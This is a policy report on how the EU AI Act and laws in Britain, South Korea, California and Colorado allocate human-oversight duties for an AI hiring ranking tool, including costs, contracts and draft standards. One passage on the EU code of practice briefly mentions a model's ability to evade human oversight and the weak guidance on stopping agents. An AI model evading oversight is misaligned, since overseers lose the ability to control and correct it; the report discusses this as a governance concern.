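Under Article 26(4), the employer must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. If a manager needlessly writes "recent graduate" in a job description, the tool may rank older applicants lower even if the small firm has designed it well. The firm can warn employers about such phrases, but the employer decides what to write.

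Changing the model is the most difficult case because it can undermine all three companies' work. Suppose the model company replaces its model with one that expresses more confidence in its answers, including the wrong ones. Low confidence triggers the alerts, so they fall from about 190 a week to 80, and recruiters might conclude that the tool has improved.

The small firm answers to the authorities for this, because it is the provider of the tool. It cannot defend itself by saying that another company changed the model. It may have a claim against the model company if it managed to negotiate a promise of notice or time to test in their agreement under Article 25(4). If the new model changes the tool substantially, the firm must also repeat its conformity assessment, unless it planned for the change in the original one.

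The companies are also likely to notice different signs of the problem. The employer sees fewer alerts but does not know why. The small firm could compare the fall in alerts across its customers if they share their figures. The model company knows what it changed but not how the tool uses the model's confidence. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. They add that a model company cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects its model to particular tools and uses it in a particular setting.

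An agent would involve still more companies. If the ranking tool also booked interviews, it might rely on a calendar service from a company that provides neither a model nor an AI system. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this the hardest version of the problem, because the Act relies mainly on contracts to make such suppliers share information. The Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

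### When the employer becomes the provider

An employer can take on the provider's duties without developing any AI of its own. Article 25(1) lists three ways this can happen:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. This could happen if a large retailer bought the ranking tool and offered it to its franchisees under the retailer's brand.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Rewriting the scoring instructions might qualify, as might using the tool to choose whom to dismiss.
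- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general office assistant to rank applicants would be doing this.

Choosing an alert threshold within the permitted range should not count as a substantial modification, because the firm planned for it, but removing the alerts might. A clear list of permitted settings therefore protects the employer as well as the applicants.

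The employer must then meet all the duties in Article 16, including a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a design that allows effective oversight. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, though it normally has to cooperate with the new provider.

The rule makes sense when the employer has redesigned the tool. It works less well for the office assistant, because the employer becomes responsible for explaining and testing a product whose inner workings it cannot see. The maker may not have to help if it has ruled out such uses.

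The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would limit how far makers of general-purpose systems can rely on disclaimers. As Gardhouse and colleagues summarise the guidelines, such a system would count as high-risk unless its maker explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant material, including instructions and contracts. Excluding those uses only in the terms of service would not be enough if the maker's other material indicates that they are feasible and foreseeable.

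A maker that advertises its assistant for "everything from invoices to hiring" would probably be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and the employer would remain a deployer. If the maker has excluded high-risk uses such as hiring, an employer that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider and has no right to the maker's help.

### What companies complain about

Providers object that they have to design oversight for workplaces they do not control. A small firm can specify that a recruiter needs six minutes per application, but the employer may allow two. If oversight then fails, the authority may ask whether the firm should have foreseen it.

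Deployers, by contrast, cannot repair a system they did not design. An employer that discovers a fault can report it, override individual scores or stop using the tool, but only the small firm or the model company can correct the fault. Suspending the tool for a month and reading every application itself would take the employer almost 1,700 hours and cost about €53,000, although its recruiters would have read some of those applications anyway.

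Companies raised similar concerns with Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), who wrote *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They spoke to companies that build AI systems, companies that use them, and civil society organisations.

Many of the companies said the Act leaves responsibility unclear, especially for general-purpose and modified models. The forklift maker Jungheinrich described a "chicken-and-egg problem", in which a provider cannot give a deployer all the information the deployer needs without knowing how the system will be used. BMW asked who takes over certain duties when a company modifies a general-purpose model so heavily that it becomes the new provider. The original developer may be the only one able to explain how it handled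 copyright or how well the model resists cyberattacks.

An unnamed European AI company blamed the decision to regulate a technology instead of products, arguing that if the law covered only products, the company selling the product would always be responsible. Judging from the ranking tool, this would not be enough. The small firm that sells it is already responsible for its design, but somebody at the employer still has to read the sample.

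Jungheinrich's problem is also less serious for the ranking tool than for a general assistant, because the small firm knows its customers will use the tool to rank applicants. The firm can test the tool on typical vacancies and describe its typical mistakes. It still needs to know about unusual uses, such as ranking volunteers for a medical trial, but it can exclude these in its instructions.

One provider interviewed reported that customers were less willing to buy because of Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, and that it had to explain the requirements and where it could help. Another interviewee, an industrial company with more than 4,000 software applications, expected almost all of them to include AI in future and feared an "insane" amount of administration. That fear seems exaggerated as far as Article 26 is concerned, because the article covers only high-risk systems, but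 the company would first have to work out which of its applications are high-risk.

The interviews show what worries companies, but not how common each worry is, because the researchers chose participants for their variety. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so companies described what they expected rather than disputes they had experienced.

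Hacker and colleagues propose removing the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) where it only repeats existing liability law. National tort law, which governs when someone must pay for harm they have caused, already requires anyone who uses a potentially harmful product to take reasonable precautions. These can include monitoring the product and stopping its use. Each company in the chain must do what is possible and reasonable given its control over the system, whether or not the Act classes the system as high-risk.

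As an example, Hacker and colleagues cite a 2013 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held Google liable for defamatory suggestions that its search engine added to users' queries. Google both built and ran the system, but they argue that the same principle applies to a company that only uses one. They would keep the duties to warn the provider and the authorities, because these add something new.

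Liability law fits the example well in one respect, because responsibility depends on how much control each company had. The employer would be responsible for skipping the sample, and the small firm for a badly designed alert. But liability law usually works only after someone has suffered harm, discovered the cause and decided to sue. A rejected applicant rarely reaches that point. As Hacker and colleagues acknowledge, there is also no public authority to enforce liability law.

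Removing the duty could also make such lawsuits harder. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that people harmed by an AI system may be able to rely on the deployer's duties under the Act when they sue under national law. An applicant has an easier case if the employer had a specific duty to monitor the tool, because the applicant doesn't first have to persuade a court that a careful employer would have monitored it.

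### How contracts shift the burden

A contract can determine who does the work and who eventually pays, but it does not stop an authority from fining the company that the Act makes responsible. Hacker and colleagues list "transfer of liability" among the problems along the supply chain, and one of their interviews shows how a customer might try this.

Tiplu, a small German health software company, sells a tool that helps write medical letters. It said that invitations to bid now contain vague clauses, such as a promise that the product "currently and in the future meets all legal requirements that may apply". If Tiplu signed such a clause, it would be promising to comply with laws that do not yet exist, using a model that another company can change.

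A customer could go further and demand that the small firm reimburse any fine. With the turnovers assumed earlier, the employer's maximum fine is €60 million, 500 times the small firm's. Such a promise may not be enforceable under national law, and the firm could not pay anyway. The employer would have a false sense of security and less reason to staff its oversight properly.

Suppliers can shift the burden too. The small firm's terms might state that the customer is solely responsible for reviewing every score, even if the screen makes a proper review almost impossible. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software suppliers have sometimes passed risk management on to their users, which makes it less effective when those users have no practical control.

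The Act leaves some room for such arrangements. When a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, Article 25(1)(a) makes it the provider "without prejudice to" contracts that allocate the duties differently. The retailer that sells the tool to its franchisees could therefore agree with the small firm that the latter will keep testing and documenting it. It is less clear whether an authority would accept the agreement as the retailer's defence if the firm failed to do so.

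The party with more bargaining power will often set the contract's terms. The employer can probably impose terms on the small firm, and the model company certainly can. The firm could therefore promise its customers that the tool will not change while its supplier reserves the right to change the model at any time. It should at least avoid promising customers more notice of changes than its supplier gives it.

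A fairer contract would make each company responsible for what it controls. The model company would announce changes, and the small firm would test them and keep the alerts working. The employer would commit to a minimum number of review hours and report how many it used. If the employer fell short, the firm could warn it and eventually withdraw access. Even if the firm did neither, an authority could tell from the figures which company had failed.

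### Responsibility inside a company

Naming the responsible company does not settle who inside it has to act. A voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025, sets detailed rules on this for some companies that build general-purpose models. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains Commitment 8 of the code. The commitment requires companies to define and allocate four responsibilities:

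- Risk oversight is supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks.
- Risk ownership is managing the risks themselves.
- Risk support and monitoring is helping the people who manage the risks and checking on their work.
- Risk assurance is providing a separate judgement on whether the arrangements are adequate.

Companies must describe this allocation in the safety framework that the code requires. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to interpret these requirements, and provides a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities.

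Commitment 8 concerns "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. It does not implement Article 14. The model company may therefore have a named manager for the risk of cyberattacks but nobody responsible for how a new version affects the ranking of women with career breaks. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the code recognises a model's ability to evade human oversight as a source of systemic risk, but gives little concrete guidance on emergency stops or other ways to control agents.

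The small firm could still borrow the idea. Article 17 already requires it to set out the responsibilities of its management and staff as part of its quality management system. With ten employees, it cannot have four departments, but it can make one person responsible for the alerts and ask another to check them. Whoever gets a bonus for reducing customers' review time should not decide whether the alerts are good enough.

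An employer could use the code's list of resources to work out what "necessary support" means for its recruiters, who need time, access to the application and someone who can answer questions about the tool. Computing power matters less, except when a recruiter wants to rerun a score with one detail changed.

### The recruiter's share of the blame

When oversight fails, the recruiter is the easiest person to blame. The duties in Article 26 bind the employer, so a recruiter who misses a wrong score does not personally face the Act's fine for breaching them. But the employer can still warn the recruiter, withhold a bonus or dismiss them. Both companies also have a reason to present the failure as the recruiter's mistake. The small firm can say that somebody approved the score, and the employer can say that it assigned a trained person.

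Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected a similar problem with the Act's ban on social scoring. Suppliers would blame bad outcomes on the authorities using their systems, and the authorities would reply that the score had never fully determined the decision. It might then be impossible to hold anyone clearly liable. When the records name a recruiter, the provider and the deployer can both blame that person.

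Records can also make recruiters look worse than they are. With the original alerts, recruiters miss 1,200 errors a year in the applications they review. If the tool records who reviewed each application, each of these errors will have a recruiter's name beside it, even though everyone worked as planned. The design of the alerts caused more of the uncorrected errors than the recruiters did, but those 1,600 errors will have no name beside them because they raised no alert.

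The employer could make the records fairer by including how much time the recruiter had and what the screen showed. It could also compare recruiters' results with those of people in tests of the same tool, rather than with perfection. Both matter when deciding whether a miss was careless.

The employer could also promise in writing that nobody will be penalised for overriding a score in good faith. This would restore much of what the Commission removed from the leaked draft in 2021. The small firm can recommend such a promise in its instructions, but an employer could refuse and argue that Article 26(3) leaves staff management to employers.

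## How rules outside the EU place the burden

Under the EU Act, every employer that uses the ranking tool must assign overseers. An employer in Britain or California could lawfully use it without them. Both places regulate decisions that software makes without real human involvement, so an employer can either follow those rules or have a person properly consider each decision, in which case the rules don't apply. South Korea requires oversight, as the EU does. Colorado gives people a right to ask for human review after a decision has gone against them.

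| Law | Applies from | Role of the human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Compulsory for "high-impact" AI |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | Real involvement takes a decision outside the rules; otherwise people can ask for a review |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | 1 January 2027 | Real involvement takes a tool outside the rules |
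| Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Review on request after an adverse decision, if commercially reasonable |

### South Korea's named supervisors

The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* confirms that the Act and its enforcement decree are in force. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, says they cover three areas: high-impact AI, the safety of very powerful models, and transparency about generative AI. Human oversight falls under high-impact AI.

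In CSET's English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, high-impact uses include public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service and the assessment of schoolchildren. Hiring and loan decisions are also high-impact, so the Act would cover the ranking tool.

The duties apply to "operators", meaning companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. The small firm is clearly an operator, but an employer that only uses the tool to fill its own vacancies may not be. If it isn't, it would have no equivalent of the EU deployer's duty to assign competent overseers.

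According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, an operator of high-impact AI must have plans for managing risks and explaining the AI, measures to protect users, and "human management and supervision". It must also keep documents proving all this for five years. Baker Botts, another law firm, says supervision means defining when and how people can intervene, building in ways to interrupt the system and roll it back, scheduling inspections, and teaching staff the system's limits and when to escalate a problem.

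These rules mostly require someone to supervise a system rather than each of its decisions. The cost therefore need not rise with the number of job applications, and one trained supervisor at the small firm might cover all fifty employers. That is cheap, but a supervisor who does not review individual applications would be unlikely to notice a wrong score.

Korea also requires operators to publish the main points of their plans and the names and contact details of the people who supervise the AI, so a rejected applicant would know whom to contact. Operators may leave out trade secrets. The EU's Article 13 has no such exception, but it requires providers to inform only deployers, not the public. Korean operators must also "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they put high-impact AI into a product (Cooley, 2026), which is a weaker duty than having to carry out the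 assessment.

The Korean government tried to limit the burden mainly by going easy on penalties. The sanction for breaching the high-impact duties is a corrective order, according to Shin & Kim. When the science ministry presented its draft decree in September 2025, it promised "minimum necessary regulation" and a guidance period before any fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes this period as a way to limit confusion and the burden on companies. A government agency also published practical guidelines on high-impact AI on the day the Act took effect, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes.

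Civil society groups and industry both criticised the draft decree. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would hurt competitiveness. On oversight, the civil society groups have the better case, because a company can do much of what the duty requires by naming a manager and writing a plan, whether or not the manager ever overrules the AI.

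### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, approved its rules on 24 July 2025. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the privacy software company Sourcepoint. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the definition that matters most. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement", and involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

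- They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second condition is the most expensive for an employer. A recruiter who sees only that an applicant scored 41 and clicks "reject" has reviewed the output but not the application, which is surely relevant. That recruiter would not meet the condition, even with training and authority.

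An employer whose recruiters meet all three conditions avoids what the National Law Review calls "burdensome compliance activities". Otherwise, people can in some contexts opt out of the automated process, and they have a right to find out how the technology contributed to a significant decision about them. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* also lists duties to notify people about certain uses. An opt-out is hard to budget for because the employer has to keep a second, manual process ready. If 5% of 200,000 applicants opted out (an invented share), recruiters would have to assess 10,000 applications without the tool.

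Sourcepoint describes the regulator's final rules as much narrower than the first draft of November 2023. The draft of November 2024 still covered technology that substantially helped a person decide, which would have included most ranking tools. CalChamber (2025), a business association, complained that this draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. The final definition leaves out tools that only help a person decide, provided that person meets the three conditions.

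This saves money for companies that already have careful reviewers. It also means that whether the rules apply depends almost entirely on the definition of involvement, which the employer is the first to apply. An employer that wrongly concludes that its recruiters are involved enough will not notify applicants, who may never learn that they had rights.

### Britain after the Data (Use and Access) Act

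With some exceptions, British law used to prohibit fully automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that prohibition with what the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted by Inside Privacy). The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). On 30 September the ICO's powers passed to a new body, the Information Commission. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) describes those powers as unchanged.

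*Rights of the data subject*, on the government's legislation website, contains the new Article 22A, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets a minister specify what does or doesn't count through regulations that Parliament must approve. A minister could therefore relax or tighten the test without a new Act.

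For now the detail is in draft guidance. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) expects a reviewer to assess every decision about a person before it takes effect, with the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limits and consider the data behind the decision. Designing the system doesn't count as review, and neither do occasional spot checks, because the decisions nobody checks remain automated.

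The draft may still change. The ICO's *Technology* page schedules the final version for winter 2026, and on 13 November the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance and code of practice on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The ICO has already applied the test to recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on hiring tools, says that most employers described their tools as only supporting human decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that in practice they were making solely automated ones. In its case study, a manager has access to every candidate's answers and a score of red, amber or green. The manager reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO considers the review of the red candidates a rubber stamp.

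If recruiters at the large employer read the top thirty of four hundred applications and reject the rest based on their scores, the same reasoning would make those 370 rejections automated decisions. The rules would then cover the applicants who most need protection, but not the thirty whose applications were properly read. That seems right, but few employers think of a single vacancy as falling under two legal regimes.

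An employer in this position can either arrange real human involvement in the decision about every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards in Article 22C. Those safeguards require it to inform people about the decision, let them put their side and contest it, and give them a human review if they ask. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this review "human intervention" and distinguishes it from "human involvement", which takes place before a decision. A reviewer needs similar training and authority for either. The employer must normally respond to a request within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

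Everyone the employer decides about in this way must receive information about the decision in their own case, including which factors contributed to it. The small firm could no longer run its comparisons only when somebody challenged a score, because each rejected applicant would need an explanation. Those explanations might cost more than the reviews.

If the tool relies on sensitive data, for example about health, Article 22B bans significant decisions made solely by automated means, except on limited grounds such as explicit consent.

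### The British regulator's cost estimate

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, puts the cost of reading the new guidance at £111 per organisation. It assumes a manager whose time costs £35 an hour, including non-wage costs, reads 14,184 words at 75 words a minute, which takes three hours and ten minutes. The ICO calls this a lower bound because several teams in a large organisation would have to read the guidance.

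The assessment also estimates that 44,000 British businesses use automated decision-making, so it would cost about £4.9 million for each of them to read the guidance once. It lists savings of £4.7 million a year from lower legal fees, or about £107 per business. But a footnote attributes these savings to the 2025 Act rather than to the guidance, so they shouldn't be counted as a benefit of the guidance.

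These sums exclude the cost of human review. The assessment covers only the costs that the guidance adds, and it attributes most other compliance costs to the legislation. It mentions the cost of handling people's requests but does not estimate it. A recruiter who spends six minutes on each application could check only about 31 in the time the manager takes to read the guidance, so £111 is a trivial part of the total cost for any busy employer.

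The figure of 44,000 is probably too low as well. It comes from a survey in which 1% of businesses said they used automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that truly automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. But its own recruitment report found that employers who called their systems "decision support" were often wrong. The report also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals, 37% of whom said they automated rejections entirely.

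### Review on request in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes a shift from general governance duties to transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The law firm Proskauer notes that the new law covers job applicants. It should apply from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

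Companies must tell people when they have used automated technology to make a consequential decision about them. If the decision goes against them, people can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", but only if a review is commercially reasonable, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. An employer with thousands of rejected applicants might argue that reviewing their cases isn't commercially reasonable. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that many of the industries likely to use such tools are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must write detailed rules before it takes effect.

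The best feature of Colorado's law is that it applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, while California's rules apply only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces the person deciding. A ranked list that determines which applications recruiters open would presumably meet Colorado's test even if a recruiter makes every final choice, so adding a nominal reviewer would not exempt the employer.

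### Requiring oversight or rewarding it

A British-style choice gives the employer with 200,000 applications a year two lawful options and an unlawful one. The figures use the earlier wage of €32 an hour. The request rate and the times in the second and third rows are invented:

| What the employer does | Yearly staff cost | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters consider every application for six minutes | €640,000 | Outside the rules |
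| The tool decides, 1% of applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 30 minutes | €32,000, plus explanations | Complies with the safeguards |
| Recruiters click through every decision in ten seconds | €18,000 | Breaks the rules, if anyone finds out |

Reviews on request would cost as much as full human involvement only if one applicant in five asked for one. Few probably would, so most large employers that compare the costs should choose automation with safeguards over the exemption meant to reward human involvement. A small employer with forty applications a year could earn the exemption with four hours of work.

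Using a nominal reviewer saves an employer €622,000 compared with real involvement but only about €14,000 compared with the safeguards. The incentive to fake involvement therefore depends mostly on how much the employer wants to avoid the safeguards. An employer that doesn't want to explain 200,000 decisions has a strong motive. If regulators made explanations easy to produce, for example by accepting a short standard format, fewer employers would have a reason to pretend. This wouldn't help with employers who sincerely believe that glancing at a red score counts as a decision, and the British findings suggest there are many of them.

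A duty of human oversight creates a similar temptation. Under the EU Act, an employer that should spend €32,000 reading flagged applications could instead click through them in ten seconds each, for less than €900. Applicants in the EU would still keep some protection, because the employer must tell them about the tool and the provider must test and document it. In Britain or California, an employer that passes off nominal review as real involvement also withholds the notice and the route to challenge that come with an automated decision. Without that notice, the applicants who could have exposed the pretence don't know there is anything to complain about.

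Reviewing some decisions also does not exempt the rest. If recruiters in Britain read only the flagged applications, the other 190,000 decisions would still be automated, so the employer would have to pay for both the alerts and the safeguards. The EU Act's proportionality rule could allow recruiters to review only the flagged applications.

The case for an exemption is that companies don't have to pay for reviewers who add little. If human review is as weak as it was in the Commission's experiment with bank and personnel staff, a cheap and quick appeal may protect people better. An appeal works when the person affected can tell that something has gone wrong. A customer whose bank has automatically frozen their account will notice within a day and knows whether they committed fraud. A rejected job applicant can't compare their application with the other 399, so a right to challenge is worth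 much less and the argument for compulsory oversight is stronger.

Legislators who prefer an exemption could at least require companies to prove they qualify for it. The British draft already advises employers to record how a person was involved in each decision. If the record also had to show whether the recruiter opened each application and how long they spent on it, a regulator could identify a recruiter who was rejecting 360 people an hour.

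## Standards and guidance

None of these laws specifies how long a recruiter must look at an application for the review to count, or what share of errors recruiters should catch. EU legislators left these details to technical standards. If the standards work as intended, the small firm can look up what effective oversight involves instead of paying for its own interpretation of Article 14.

### The presumption of conformity

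A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the Commission's request, that sets out one way to meet a legal requirement. The Commission assigned the standards for high-risk AI to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. Each draft then goes through an enquiry, in which the public can comment and the national bodies vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

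Citation gives the standard its legal effect. A system that follows a cited standard counts as meeting the requirements that the standard covers, and the European Commission explains that public authorities then have to prove otherwise. With a cited standard, the small firm must show that it followed each clause, rather than persuade a regulator that its alerts and explanations make effective oversight possible.

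Providers may comply in some other way, but they then lose this presumption, which protects only providers. According to the European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies, it covers requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so an employer can't use it to show that its recruiters have the time and authority that Article 26 requires.

The most obvious saving is on legal advice. Suppose 100 providers of hiring tools each pay a lawyer for 40 hours to work out what "effective" means (both figures are invented). At €250 an hour, the lowest rate in the 2021 study, they spend €1 million and may get 100 different answers. If they could each spend two days reading a standard instead, at a cost of about €480 each, they would save nearly all of that.

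A standard could save far more by settling how much review is enough. Reading every application costs the employer €640,000 a year, while reading only those that raise an alert costs €32,000. A provider that relies on alerts today risks a regulator finding them too weak. A cited standard that accepted alerts for this kind of tool would remove most of that risk. But a standard could also reject alerts as insufficient, which would make oversight more expensive.

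A standard would also help buyers. Tiplu's customers wanted it to promise that its product would meet all present and future laws, and a promise to meet a named standard would be clearer for both sides. Buyers would still find it hard to compare products, because a product either conforms or doesn't. Two ranking tools could both pass even if recruiters catch twice as many errors with one as with the other. Buyers would learn more if the standard specified which figures providers should report and how to measure them.

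CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and help turn regulation into "usable engineering practice". The recitals of the 2026 amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" partly to late standards. Neither source gives a figure. The Commission cited the first AI Act standard only in October 2026, so nobody has had time to measure any savings.

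### What the draft on human oversight covers

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. Its contents, listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), include the topics on the left below. The right-hand column applies them to the ranking tool:

| Topic | Where it matters for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Recruiters may have days to correct a ranking, but only until the letters go out to stop a rejection |
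| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Matters mainly if the firm turns the tool into an agent that acts on its own |
| Overload and conflict | Alerts arrive in bursts when vacancies close |
| Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring | The weekly sample is a retrospective review, and the flagged applications are alert-triggered |
| Conditions for measures that deployers carry out | The firm depends on employers to read the sample |
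| Awareness of automation bias, and tests for it | Recruiters may accept wrong scores |
| Disregard, override, reverse and safe state | Recruiters need to be able to ignore a score, replace it, withdraw a rejection or stop the tool |

Which oversight measures can work depends largely on how much time people have to react. A retrospective review may be enough if an employer can still invite a candidate whom a recruitment tool ranked too low. A recruitment agent that sends rejections immediately needs a check before it acts. For a system that helps stabilise an electricity grid, even an alert may come too late for a person to intervene.

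A standard can't create an exemption that Article 14 lacks, so where real-time intervention is infeasible, it can at most specify what the provider must do instead. If a standard simply excused the provider from oversight, the Commission should refuse to cite it.

The part on deployers could clarify who is responsible for what. It has separate headings for the conditions under which deployers may carry out a measure, for "limitations on residual risk", and for notifications. The second heading suggests a limit on how much risk a provider may leave for its customers to manage. Such a limit would make it harder for a competitor to win customers with instructions that require very little checking.

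The clause on testing for automation bias takes up less than a page, while the requirements for remote biometric identification fill about two. That leaves little room to specify how many errors a test should contain, how rare they should be or what share overseers should catch. Those choices determined whether the earlier test of the ranking tool cost €2,500 or €62,000. If the clause leaves them open, two providers could both test for automation bias and get results that aren't comparable.

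Some ideas in the biometric clauses could be useful elsewhere. One covers technical measures to block identification outputs that no one has reviewed, and another covers ways to keep human reviewers independent of each other. The small firm could similarly block rejections until someone has opened the application, and hide one recruiter's opinion from a second who checks the same case.

A product standard has limited influence over the people who oversee the product. The European Commission plans to assess the AI standards using a checklist under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. But effective oversight also depends on the overseer and the workplace. The standard can require training material, for example, but it probably can't require an employer to give recruiters six minutes per application.

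### After the enquiry

Comments on the draft closed in Germany on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result. On 21 October, the European Parliament's research service reported that only the standard on quality management systems was finished and that the others were still in development. That standard, EN 18286, gives an idea of how long the remaining steps could take:

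| Step | Quality management | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry closed | End of January 2026 | 7 October 2026 (Germany) |
| Result of the enquiry | Not enough votes in favour | Not announced |
| Standard adopted | 12 July 2026 | Not yet |
| Presumption of conformity | From 14 October 2026 | Not yet |

The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, reports that the draft standard on quality management received 1,288 comments at enquiry and missed the required approval both by number of countries and by population. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to deal with disputed comments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version in July, and the Commission's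 decision to cite it took effect in October.

If the human oversight draft takes equally long, providers could rely on it from about 20 June 2027, less than six months before Article 14 applies to hiring tools. A successful enquiry could bring that date forward, while a further rejection by the national bodies or the Commission could delay it past December.

The small firm can already use EN 18286 to set up its quality management system, which is probably its largest single compliance cost. But the standard supports Article 17, and following it creates no presumption that recruiters can oversee the tool effectively.

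### International guidance

ISO and IEC, the global standards organisations, have their own draft, ISO/IEC 42105, which ETUC describes as guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), comments on it closed in Germany on 16 February 2026.

The European draft contains requirements and an annex that matches its clauses to the Act, so the Commission can cite it. ISO/IEC 42105 offers only guidance, and following it creates no presumption of conformity. The guidance could still help a firm that sells in both Europe and South Korea describe its oversight to all its customers in the same terms.

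The EU often adopts international standards, but the Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, for the AI Act. It found that the standard's concept of risk and its purpose differ from those of Article 17. A company certified under the standard therefore still has to show separately that it meets the Act.

### The Spanish guide and one of its procedures

Official guidance is free and can come out sooner than a standard. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, developed its guide to human oversight during a pilot sandbox, a programme in which companies try out AI systems with a regulator's help. In the version of 10 December 2025, AESIA presents the guide as a stopgap until the harmonised standards are ready.

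Its "forced error" procedure, which tests overseers for automation bias, works as follows:

1. The provider makes the deliberate mistakes available only in a test environment, because a false output in live use could cause real harm.
2. The deployer runs realistic cases through the system before launch, and later as part of staff training.
3. The overseer has to notice each wrong output, mark it as wrong and enter the right one.
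4. The deployer analyses the answers to judge how well its staff can monitor the system.

In AESIA's example, an insulin pump system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to catch it.

An employer could test a recruiter with 400 applications, 20 of which have false scores. Reviewing them at six minutes each would cost €1,280. If the recruiter found nine of the 20, the catch rate would be 45%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%. AESIA sets neither a minimum number of errors nor a pass mark, so an employer can use the procedure to detect a problem with its recruiters but not to establish that they are good enough.

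The guide also distinguishes three levels of human control. A "human in command" has ultimate responsibility and must always be present. A "human in the loop" approves each action before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" checks actions afterwards and can reverse them. AESIA does not particularly recommend checking afterwards for high-risk systems, because some harm is hard to undo.

That advice may conflict with the draft standard, which treats retrospective review as one of three types of measure. A firm that relied mainly on the weekly sample might satisfy the standard and still worry that a Spanish regulator would object. If the Commission cited the standard, the firm would have the presumption of conformity and the guide's advice would matter much less. Until then, a careful provider has reason to follow the stricter text, which raises its costs.

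### What the Commission has published and what it has promised

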